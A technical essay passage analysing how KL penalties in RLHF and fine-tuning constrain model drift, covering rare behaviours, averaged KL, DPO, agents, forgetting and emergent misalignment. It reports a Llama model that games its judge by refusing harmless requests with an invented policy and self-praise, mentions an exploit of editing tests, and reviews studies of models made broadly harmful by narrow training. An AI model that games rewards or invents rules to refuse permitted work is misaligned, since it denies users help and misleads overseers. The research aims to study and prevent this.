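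KL divergence depends only on probabilities, so it does not distinguish sentences from plans. With β = 0.05 and an extra reward of 1 point, the optimal policy shows a behavior about half the time if the reference shows it once in about 485 million (e^20) responses. With the same extra reward, a much more common behavior would dominate and a much rarer one would stay rare. A well-written argument for editing the tests is very likely more common than that in the reference. By contrast, the 133-token string that Kwa and colleagues found would need an extra reward of about 67 points to appear half the time. A KL penalty can therefore exclude most gibberish and still permit a fluent exploit, as the commenter on the post described.

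The KL penalty doesn't even guarantee natural text. The silent teacher's conversations look nothing like ordinary ones, but they fit within 20 nats because after several blank turns, another is easy to predict. The penalty excludes text that remains improbable token after token.

Liu and colleagues found that when the judge reasoned before giving its score, a trained Llama model learned a fluent exploit. It refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, by writing out an invented platform policy that forbade them, and it added a note praising the refusal. The researchers found this strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge gave such answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the strategy. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model scored 89.6%, ahead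 of Gemini 2.5.

This run had no KL penalty toward the reference, so it isn't evidence that a penalty would have failed. It did have GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which is the kind of restraint the post relies on. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, as if the policy had gradually found the strategy and then exploited it. Limits on single updates don't prevent this, because many small changes add up. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps would give about 100 times the KL.

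The post's view that training tends to stay with familiar choices has better support. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares language models before and after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. Even at positions where the two models' predictions differed strongly, the trained model's most likely token had rarely been very improbable in the original model. Some of the restraint that people credit to the KL penalty may therefore come from the way reinforcement learning samples and reinforces responses.

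However, a rare plan can contain no rare tokens. If a strategy depends on ten choices that the reference would each make 10% of the time, the whole strategy has a probability of one in 10 billion and requires 23 nats. Each choice would still look unremarkable in a token-by-token comparison. The same study found that previously improbable tokens became favorites substantially more often when the algorithm allowed larger increases in probability. This supports the post's claim that limits on individual updates matter, even though they cannot cap the total change.

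## What an average over training prompts leaves free

Developers usually report KL as an average over training prompts, because the training objective defines the penalty that way:

$$\bar K_D=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

A policy can keep this average low and still behave very differently from the reference on prompts that D leaves out or seldom includes.

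### Prompts with little or no weight

Suppose the kettle company trains its assistant only on questions about kettles, and customers later ask about refunds. Refund questions have no weight in the average, so a policy that matches the reference on every kettle question but insults customers who ask about refunds has a measured KL of zero. Raising β doesn't change this, because β multiplies a divergence of zero. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't constrain the refund answers either, because it comes from maximizing the objective separately for each prompt, and for a prompt outside D, every distribution over responses gives the same objective.

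A familiar question can also fall outside D if its context changes. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. A safety instruction came before every training request, so in the runs that used GRPO, the KL penalty compared the trained and reference models only with that instruction present. The team removed the instruction for testing because people who run open models may not include one. They note that the small KL values in the training logs put no limit on how much the rate of unsafe answers could change without the instruction, although the rate barely changed in their tests.

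Even with the instruction present, the guarantee would have been weak. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of an unsafe answer to √(K/2) for a KL of K nats. The logged KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, and responses averaged roughly 770 tokens, so the KL for a whole response could have been almost 1.5 nats. That gives a limit of about 85 percentage points, whereas using the per-token KL by mistake would give 3.

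A similar problem affects prompts that are rare in D. As in the earlier example of an agent that changed its behavior after a certain email, a 20-nat change in behavior on one prompt in 1,000 raises the average by only 0.02 nats. An average of 1 nat allows such changes on 5% of prompts. A developer who sees the average go from 0.30 to 0.32 nats can't tell whether every answer has changed slightly or one kind of question now always gets a bizarre answer.

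### A fixed price or a shared budget

A switch on a rare prompt adds little to the average KL, but with a fixed β, the prompt's rarity does not make the switch more favorable under the objective. The objective multiplies both the reward and the KL on a prompt by that prompt's share of D, so the share does not affect the best policy for that prompt. With β = 0.05, a 20-nat switch must raise the reward by at least 1 point on the prompts where it happens to offset its KL penalty, whether those are half of all prompts or one in 1,000.

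A budget on the average works differently because the policy can use more KL on one prompt if it uses less on others. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 allows a behavior that earns an extra 0.5 points, and the reference shows this behavior once in 485 million (e^20) responses. On all other prompts, every response earns the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by changing. The table lists how often the best policy would show the behavior on the rare prompt.

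| Rule | Frequency on the rare prompt |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, β = 0.05 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Budget of 0.02 nats on every prompt separately | 0.16% |
| Budget of 0.02 nats on the average | 100% |

The average budget allows full adoption because the other 999 prompts use none of it. In general, training uses an average budget wherever an extra nat increases reward the most. That may be on ordinary questions or on the few prompts where the reward model's errors are largest.

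A fixed penalty can be less safe than a separate budget for each prompt. If the extra reward were 1.5 points instead of 0.5, the policy would show the behavior on the rare prompt more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.05, while the separate budget would still limit it to 0.16%.

Adjusting the penalty coefficient β toward a target KL, as early RLHF did, makes the penalty act more like a budget for average KL. *ARES* (2025) describes a similar controller for training multimodal reasoning models. If most prompts need little KL, such a controller lowers β for all of them, including those where a strong penalty matters.

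Theorists often assume the stricter rule. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on heavy-tailed rewards, define RLHF with a KL limit that holds for every prompt, and Cohen and colleagues take the maximum KL divergence over everything the agent might observe. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which limits the size of each training update, derives a limit that applies in every state and then replaces it with an average as a heuristic. The two versions performed similarly in its experiments. This is good evidence that the average works for improving task performance, but a large change in a state that almost never occurs would hardly affect overall performance.

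### What a sample misses

Developers also have to estimate the average from samples. If a policy shows some behavior once in 10,000 responses, the chance that 10,000 independent responses contain no example is

$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37$$

A developer would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior. A training batch of 1,000 responses would include it less than 10% of the time. When it is absent, the KL estimate does not reflect it, so the penalty does not discourage it in that update. The reward does not encourage it either, but the behavior can still become more common as a side effect of other changes.

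Generating more responses to the same prompts helps only up to a point. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on the gap between the objective measured on a sample and its true average. With n prompts and m responses to each, the sampling part of the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

$$(1+2\beta c)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nm}}\right)$$

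when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the software clips every log-ratio to the range from −c to c. Take β = 0.05, c = 10 and 95% confidence. Eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts give a limit of 0.13 points. One response to each of 8,000 prompts gives 0.07, for the same number of responses. With unlimited responses to 1,000 prompts, the limit would still be 0.09, because the sample might not represent the other prompts well.

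The clipping in this formula reduces noise, since one response with an enormous log-ratio could otherwise dominate a batch. But it also limits how strongly the penalty can discourage rare behaviors. With β = 0.05 and c = 10, the penalty on a response never exceeds 0.5 points, however improbable the response is under the reference. The 20-nat behavior in the earlier example would need an extra reward of about 1 point without clipping, but any extra reward above 0.5 is enough with it.

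Tang and colleagues recommend choosing c so that it clips a certain share of the most extreme log-ratios. Their rule would clip about 13% for the sample of 1,000 prompts with eight responses each. The rule balances two kinds of estimation error, but a behavior that the reference almost never shows will have some of the most extreme log-ratios. They also note that the error from clipping does not shrink as the sample grows.

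Deployment makes rare behaviors more important, because the number of responses is so much larger. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) contrast evaluations of hundreds or thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process every day. If the i-th query has a probability p_i of producing some behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once is

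$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

For a probability of one in 10,000 on every query, this is 10% after 1,000 queries and practically 100% after a million.

The probability of the behavior usually differs between queries, and much of the risk comes from the few queries where it is highest. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate this probability for each query, instead of recording only whether one response showed the behavior, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

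*PosteriorBench* (2026) also starts from the difficulty of finding rare behaviors by ordinary sampling, which soon becomes impractical. It tests algorithms that search for probable transcripts in which a chosen behavior occurs. Such transcripts could show a developer what a rare failure looks like, if the developer knows which behavior to look for.

### From training prompts to deployment

The training average does limit the average in deployment if D covers the same prompts. Let P be the distribution of prompts in deployment, and suppose that no prompt is more than w times as common there as in training. Since a KL divergence is never negative,

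$$\bar K_P=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathrm{KL}_x\;\le\;w\sum_x D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}_x=w\,\bar K_D$$

where KL_x is the divergence on prompt x. If refund questions make up 1% of the training prompts and 20% of customers' questions, w is 20, assuming that the two sets of refund questions are otherwise alike. A training average of 0.5 nats then guarantees an average of at most 10 nats in deployment. The policy reaches this limit if it diverges by 50 nats on refund questions and matches the reference everywhere else.

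If the training prompts include no refund questions, w is infinite and the bound limits nothing. The same happens if even one question in a billion is of a new kind. The developer can still apply the bound to the familiar prompts alone, but this gives no information about the new kind.

If D is the training set itself, w is infinite for almost any real assistant, because people write messages that the set does not contain word for word. The bound is useful only if D is the wider distribution from which the company drew its training prompts. The company then has to estimate the average over D from a sample, with the errors described above, and judge whether a new message is of a familiar kind.

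*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) uses the same ratio, w, in a guarantee about reward. A policy trained on N comparisons between responses falls short of the best achievable reward on new prompts by an amount at most proportional to w/√N. The same guarantee therefore requires 400 times as many comparisons when w is 20 as when w is 1.

To check whether w was finite for two public benchmarks, the researchers represented each prompt as a list of 1,536 numbers and plotted the prompts along two main directions of variation in the training data. They took the overlap as a sign that the condition approximately held. This is weak evidence, because two groups of prompts can overlap in those two directions and be completely separate in others.

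### Whose responses count

The KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so the policy has to generate them during training. Reinforcement learning does this anyway. Offline methods avoid the extra computation by training on a fixed dataset of responses, usually written before training began.

The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each prompt, the dataset contains a response that raters preferred, y⁺, and one that they rejected, y⁻. Training minimizes

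$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). DPO's inventors derived this from the KL-penalized objective, and it contains the same β and the same reference. But it uses the log-ratios only for responses in the dataset.

Suppose the reference answers the kettle question briefly about as often as it answers with padding, and makes a threat once in a million responses. The dataset contains only brief and padded answers. One policy gives brief answers 80% of the time and padded ones 20%. Another gives brief answers 8% of the time, padded ones 2%, and threats 90%. The ratio of brief to padded answers is 4 in both cases, so the DPO loss is the same. But the KL from the reference is 0.19 nats for the first policy and 12.1 nats for the second.

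The loss allows probability to move to responses outside the dataset, though training does not have to end in threats. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) explains that the preferred response can become less probable during DPO training, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. That probability goes to responses that the loss does not supervise. This can be useful if the model has learned enough to shift it toward better answers than any in the dataset.

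Song, Swamy and colleagues prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that the problem remains even if DPO learns the dataset well. The log-ratios of a DPO policy imply a reward for each response. Even if these implied rewards are nearly correct on average over the reference's responses, the policy's KL from the reference can be infinite. The proof uses a response that has zero probability under the reference. In an ordinary language model the KL would normally be finite, but nothing in the loss keeps it small.

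For online training with a KL penalty, Song and colleagues prove a limit. The optimal policy must score at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference, which has no divergence from itself. The penalty therefore can't exceed the reward the policy has gained. If rewards lie between −R and R, this gives

$$\beta\,\bar K_D\le 2R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar K_D\le\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

For a reward between 0 and 1, the gain is at most 1 point, so with β = 0.05 the limit on the KL divergence is 20 nats. Online training therefore has a guarantee that DPO lacks, but 20 nats is enough for the trained model to always show a behavior that the reference shows once in 485 million responses.

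The team's own method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), combines the two approaches. It applies the DPO loss to the fixed dataset and adds a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref), computed from new responses that the policy generates to the same prompts. Nobody has to rate these responses, because the penalty needs only their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The team compared HyPO with DPO on a summarization task, using two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

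| Model and method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 nats |
| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 nats |
| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 nats |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 nats |

These are averages over three training runs. The KL penalty on new responses reduced the divergence by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, and the summaries improved. HyPO also kept the KL lower than DPO did when training ran for five passes through the data instead of one. But 27 nats is still large for a summary of at most 53 tokens.

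Other offline methods have tried to regularize without generating new responses. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), because it can be estimated from a dataset of the reference's responses alone. This divergence mainly penalizes a policy for making the reference's usual responses less likely. If a policy makes threats half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference, the divergence is only about 0.69 nats, even if the reference would make a threat once in 10^100 responses.

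*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) finds that the regularization in a broad family of offline losses acts roughly like a squared penalty on differences between log-ratios in the dataset. Reducing that penalty does not always reduce the KL.

Online measurement solves only part of the problem, because HyPO checks the policy's current responses only on prompts from the training dataset.

### Agents that change their own inputs

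In a conversation or an agent's task, the distinction between prompts and responses is less clear, because each response becomes part of the next input. If a user replies in the same way to the same messages whichever model wrote them, the change in how common a particular history s_h becomes depends only on the models:

$$\frac{P_\pi(s_h)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_h)}=\prod_{i<h}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}$$

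Here s_i is the conversation before the model's i-th response, y_i. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference to give a certain kind of reply at each of ten turns, a conversation with ten such replies becomes 1,024 times as common. This ratio serves as w whenever a developer measures KL on old conversations.

Suppose the kettle company's agent opens an administrator page in one episode in 1,000 under the reference policy, and training raises this to one in two. The company measures the KL as an average over recorded episodes from the reference. A 20-nat change in what the agent does on that page adds only 0.02 nats to this average. In deployment the agent opens the page 500 times as often, so the same change adds 10 nats.

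*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in dialogue training. A common shortcut treats all earlier turns as a fixed prompt and trains only the last response. The earlier turns come from another model, so the policy never learns to deal with the consequences of its own replies. REFUEL, the paper's method, instead has the current policy hold whole conversations with a simulated user. It then generates two alternative responses at a chosen turn and continues both conversations to the end to compare their rewards. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model did better than the alternatives in later turns and outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model in long conversations.

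REFUEL corrects the mix of conversations, but it penalizes divergence from the previous version of the policy, so it doesn't limit the total change from the original model. A whole-episode KL toward a fixed reference, measured on the policy's own episodes, would do both. It includes every page the agent's actions lead to during training, but it still depends on how the training environment responds. If real users or websites behave in ways the simulation never does, the agent again faces inputs with no weight in the average.

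A penalty may help with this shift in practice. *GUI-Libra (2026)* trained agents to operate graphical interfaces and compared their scores on recorded single steps with their success on complete live tasks. The two measures agreed much more closely for models trained with a small KL penalty than for those trained without one, although both groups earned nearly the same training rewards. An agent that stays near the reference is more likely to meet the situations in which the developers tested it.

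### What connects seen and unseen prompts

So far, the mathematics has assumed that the policy's distribution can be set separately for every prompt. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption, but add that a real language model is less flexible because the same parameters determine its responses to many prompts. A penalty on kettle questions can therefore also restrain the answers to refund questions, and a reward for flattery on kettle questions can make the refund answers flattering.

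Latif and colleagues describe this connection for small changes in the model's weights. If u is the list of changes, the average KL over training prompts is approximately

$$\bar K_D\approx\tfrac12\,u^{\top}F\,u$$

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each combination of weight changes affects the model's responses to the training prompts. Some combinations hardly affect them. Training can move the weights a long way in those directions at almost no cost in KL, whatever happens on other prompts.

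In a hypothetical model, a single adjustable weight affects an unwanted behavior 100 times as strongly on refund questions as on kettle questions. The reference model shows the behavior in 1 of every 1,000 responses to either kind of question. Changing the weight enough to raise the behavior's log-odds by 0.1 on kettle questions raises them by 10 on refund questions. The behavior then appears in about 0.11% of responses to kettle questions, with a KL of 0.000005 nats, and in 96% of responses to refund questions, with a KL of 6.4 nats.

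If the weight affected both kinds of question equally, the penalty on kettle questions would include the full 6.4 nats and restrain the change on refund questions just as much. Real networks may be close to either case, and we can't determine which from the formula for the penalty. But developers can measure the KL on any new prompts they have, without raters or a reward model, by sampling responses from the policy and comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to them.

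## How models changed on prompts outside training

In experiments, a KL penalty on training prompts has sometimes limited how much a model changes on other prompts. It did not reliably protect existing skills such as mathematics. It was better at keeping harmful behavior from spreading beyond the training topic, but that evidence comes from a few supervised training runs, in which a model learns to reproduce supplied answers.

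### How well KL predicts lost skills

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, learned to handle customers' requests through RLHF but got worse at some standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage of text. Ouyang and colleagues tried to repair the losses in a model with 1.3 billion parameters by raising the KL coefficient. Even with a coefficient of 2.0, 100 times the default, the model did not fully recover on either test, and its reward on held-out prompts fell considerably.

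Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training repaired the losses with little effect on the reward. The KL penalty compared the model with its reference only on customers' requests, while the pretraining text covered a far wider range.

Later studies measured the KL on a new task and compared it with the skills lost on other tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) took a small network that had learned to classify pictures of digits and clothing, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. The digit task had many correct solutions because the network only had to name a digit of the right parity, such as any even digit for a picture of a 4.

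Before this further training, an ideal network would name each of the five even digits 20% of the time. A network that kept doing so would be perfectly accurate with a KL of zero. One that always answered 0 would be just as accurate, but its KL from the original would be log 5, or about 1.6 nats.

Across about 500 runs for each training method, a simple curve based on the KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the network's weights had moved. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, where the KL explained 71% of the variation.

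In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The correlation between KL and the average loss on other tasks was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in that loss.

Much of this correlation reflects the difference between training methods. For the two smaller models, the researchers published results from reinforcement learning and two kinds of supervised training on each task. Reinforcement learning always produced the smallest KL and the least forgetting. But in four of the six comparisons between the supervised methods, the model with the larger KL forgot less. One Qwen model had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks, while a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning had a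 KL of 70.6 and lost no points.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught models new facts from documents and found no consistent relationship between KL and forgetting. Their eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each used only six trained models, so it would need an absolute value above about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. These results therefore neither confirm nor refute the earlier ones.

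The studies also differ in which KL they measured.

| Experiment | Direction of the KL | Relationship with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, small network | KL(reference‖policy) | R² = 0.96 |
| The same network | KL(policy‖reference) | R² = 0.93 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, language model | KL(reference‖policy) | R² = 0.71 |
| Chen and colleagues | KL(reference‖policy) | Correlation 0.52 |
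| Padmanabhan and colleagues | Not stated | Correlations from −0.55 to +0.54 |

Most of these figures measure KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. That direction suits the study of forgetting, but the divergence can stay small when a policy adopts a rare behavior, as in the earlier example of threats. The two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the small network, but they may not predict rare harmful behavior equally well.

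### Whether lowering the KL prevents the loss

A correlation between KL and forgetting does not show how a KL penalty would affect forgetting. For example, a higher learning rate could increase both, even if KL had no effect on forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues came closer to a causal test by changing the training labels of their small network. They drew labels from the original network's distribution, restricted to correct answers. Among distributions that give only correct answers, this one has the lowest KL(policy‖reference). Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that a solution closer to the original can preserve other skills, but developers rarely have such labels for a language model.

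Chen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with the KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without it. Removing the penalty made little difference to what the models gained or lost, except when Llama models learned instruction following. However, there was little forgetting for the penalty to prevent. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate in a conversation test was 41.6% before training, 42.0% after reinforcement learning with the penalty on the game Countdown, and 0.0% after supervised training on the same game.

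The researchers attribute the difference to the source of the training answers. Reinforcement learning reinforces answers the current model already produces, while supervised training can pull the model toward text it would rarely write. Supervised training caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

A KL penalty has more drift to limit when a model undergoes supervised training on outside text. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 while training models on 5,000 synthetic news articles. The table shows scores on a mathematics test and on questions about the new facts in the articles.

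| Model | Mathematics before training | Mathematics after, without and with penalty | New facts after, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 37.2 | 23.9 → 36.2 | 44.6 → 37.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.9 | 24.5 → 27.6 | 40.9 → 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9 | 14.7 → 16.1 | 35.1 → 33.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.7 | 71.9 → 70.3 | 35.4 → 30.8 |

The penalty preserved nearly all of the smallest model's mathematical ability but lowered its score on the new facts by about seven points. For Qwen3 8B, it reduced learning without preserving any mathematics. A penalty can even prevent a model from learning its new task without protecting its old skills. When Qwen 2.5 3B was trained on biomedical documents with the penalty, its score on biomedical questions did not change, but its mathematics score still fell from 37.2 to 28.2.

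### A penalty on harmful answers

Training can also add unwanted behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write code with hidden security flaws and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model harmful much more broadly.

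Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty on the harmful examples alone could prevent this. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, with 5,400 examples in each set. For each example, training minimized

$$-\log\pi(y\mid x)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

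The first term rewards the model for reproducing the harmful answer y. The second term compares the trained and original models' next-token probabilities along that answer, whereas the usual penalty in reinforcement learning averages over responses that the trained model writes. The coefficient λ has the same role as β.

The team then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training topics, each in three formats, and 30 unused questions from the training topic. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and the team counted an answer as misaligned if it was harmful and reasonably coherent. Of the original model's answers to the general questions, 0.08% were misaligned. The table shows the rates after training with no penalty and with λ = 0.1.

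| Training topic | General questions, without → with penalty | Training topic, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% → 0.38% | 51.60% → 25.69% |
| Law | 25.29% → 2.21% | 22.73% → 8.73% |
| Medicine | 19.75% → 1.58% | 51.73% → 35.77% |
| Security | 26.25% → 2.04% | 16.83% → 6.57% |

Misaligned answers to general questions fell by more than 90% for every topic, even though the penalty never used general questions. Harmful answers within the training topics fell less, by between 31% and 62%. The answers also became more coherent, so the drop was not merely the result of nonsense answers that don't count as misaligned. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. After training on medical data, its rate of misaligned answers to general questions fell from 35.42% to 2.50%, and its rate of harmful answers to medical questions fell from 64.33% to 37.67%.

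Each figure comes from a single training run, and the general test has only 24 question variants. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used the same 24 variants to compare runs with different learning-rate schedules. Some runs scored 16 or 17 points higher on a 100-point safety scale than others that had learned the training data less well. On a set of 320 questions, such gaps shrank to about 2 points. Kaczér and colleagues also give two figures for the same legal setting, 2.21% and 2.96%. The large reductions across four topics and two model sizes are hard to explain by noise, but small differences between methods mean little.

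### Restraint or slower learning

The penalty might have kept the model from generalizing from the harmful examples, or it might only have kept the model from learning them. The results at different penalty strengths help distinguish these explanations.

| λ | Medical data: general questions | Medical data: medical questions | Code data: general questions | Code data: code questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
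| 0 | 19.75% | 51.73% | 4.01% | 51.60% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% | 1.08% | 52.50% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% | 0.54% | 50.23% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% | 0.38% | 25.69% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% | 0.04% | 7.46% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 0.79% | 0.04% | 5.68% |

At λ = 0.3 or above, the model learned little of the harmful behavior even in the training topic, so there was little to generalize. Weak penalties were more selective. At 0.03, harmful answers to general questions fell by about half after medical training and by 87% after code training, while the rates within those topics hardly changed. The effect was less selective for law, where harm fell by 27% on general questions and 14% on legal questions.

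A simple calculation shows why a weak penalty can leave the training topic untouched. Suppose that the original model gives a harmful medical answer with probability p, and that every training example contains one. Considering only whether an answer is harmful, the best policy gives harmful answers with a probability q that satisfies

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{\lambda q}$$

If p is 1 in 1,000, q is nearly 100% at λ = 0.03, 97% at 0.1, 49% at 0.3 and 18% at 1.0. Below a certain strength, the penalty barely affects what the model does on the training prompts. A penalty this weak can still influence how the model fits the data, and so what it does on other prompts.

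But slower learning could produce a similar pattern. Harm on the training topic might peak early in training while harm on general questions keeps growing. A model that learned more slowly would then show all of the harm on the training topic but only part of the harm on general questions.

Some evidence supports this possibility. Zhang and colleagues trained models on harmful examples without a KL penalty and found that general misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. On their 320 questions, the correlation between a run's training loss and its alignment score was 0.84, so runs with higher losses tended to give safer answers. Across several learning-rate schedules, they found no run that had learned the data equally well but stayed substantially safer.

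A decisive test would compare a penalized model with an earlier checkpoint of an unpenalized model that had learned the harmful data equally well. Gao and colleagues made this kind of comparison for reward models and found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. Kaczér and colleagues did not run such a test. Their sweep shows that general harm doesn't fall only in proportion to narrow harm, but it doesn't show that the penalty did more than stopping training at a well-chosen point would have done.

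The protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the misalignment returned after a little more training without the penalty.

### What the penalty kept the model from learning

Harmful examples are a special case because a developer may be glad if a model fails to learn them. To see how the penalty would affect learning a legitimate but unusual task, Kaczér and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with redefined symbols. In one version, plus and times changed places, so "4 + 2" equaled 8.

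Without a penalty, the model solved between 30% and 38% of the problems in the three redefined versions. With λ = 0.1, it solved 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. On ordinary arithmetic, it solved 48% with the penalty and 37% without it.

The likely reason is that the original model is almost certain about ordinary arithmetic. Suppose it gives the redefined answer a probability of one in 10 billion at some token. By the formula above, the best policy at λ = 0.1 would produce that token only 44% of the time. A solution with five such tokens would be correct in fewer than 2% of attempts. Rudner and colleagues saw a similar problem in robots, where overconfident reference policies led to extremely large KL penalties for useful corrections.

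New material does not always cause this difficulty. The team also trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored 0%. After training, it scored 41.6% without a penalty and 44.6% with one. The answers were phrases from a passage in the prompt, so the original model may have given them a reasonable probability even though it never produced the exact answer.

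In a small test of reinforcement learning, stronger KL penalties led to lower final scores on school mathematics. Without a penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7%. It reached 87.7% with β = 0.1 and 78.3% with β = 0.3. With β = 1.0, it ended at 61.3%, slightly below where it had started. These scores are averages over three runs. The team did not use this experiment to study harmful behavior.

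### Training on general prompts as well

Developers can also protect general behavior by adding general prompts to the training data, as Ouyang and colleagues did with pretraining text. Kaczér and colleagues used a method called *interleaving*, mixing harmless questions and answers from a public dataset into the harmful examples.

They tried three sources of answers. The first was a random sample from the dataset. The second was a selection of examples to which misaligned models gave much lower probability than an aligned model did. This selection left out refusals, which had made the trained model's other answers less coherent. For the third, the original model wrote new answers to randomly chosen questions.

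The table gives the rates of misaligned answers after training on medical data. Percentages in the first column show the amount of general data relative to the harmful data.

| Method | 7B: general | 7B: medical | 32B: general | 32B: medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.75% | 51.73% | 35.42% | 64.33% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% | 2.50% | 37.67% |
| Random examples, 5% | 4.42% | 52.00% | 11.33% | 59.13% |
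| Selected examples, 5% | 1.48% | 52.35% | 7.89% | 59.20% |
| Original model's answers, 20% | 4.92% | 52.23% | 2.25% | 61.96% |

For the smaller model, the selected examples reduced general misalignment about as much as the KL penalty did, without preventing the model from learning the medical data. The examples also didn't interfere with redefined arithmetic. However, about 11% of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 0.5% with the penalty. For the larger model, the original model's own answers gave the best combination of results, with 0.4% of general answers incoherent.

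Training on the original model's answers to general prompts effectively constrains KL(π_ref‖π) on those prompts because, as in imitation training, the average loss can fall only if that divergence falls. In the deployment bound, this gives general prompts some weight in the training average, but KL in this direction only weakly penalizes new, rare answers.

Interleaving did not remove the harmful medical answers. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success, because they want a method that lets customers train a model for their own purposes without making it broadly harmful. A company that wanted to avoid bad medical advice would need another safeguard. The general test questions were also everyday requests like those in the added data, so the result is little evidence about prompts that resemble neither set.

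### Why a narrow penalty might affect general answers

The KL penalty was not computed on general prompts, so it must have affected the model's behavior on them through weights that the model also uses for the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues looked for this connection in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. For each prompt, they recorded the activations before and after training on harmful examples and took the difference.

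They then found the main directions in which the activations on training prompts had shifted, and tried to rebuild the shifts on evaluation prompts from those directions alone. With 128 directions, the rebuilt shifts at the last token of the prompt had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real ones, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. So training on financial advice or insecure code had shifted the model's activations on unrelated questions in largely the same directions as on the training questions.

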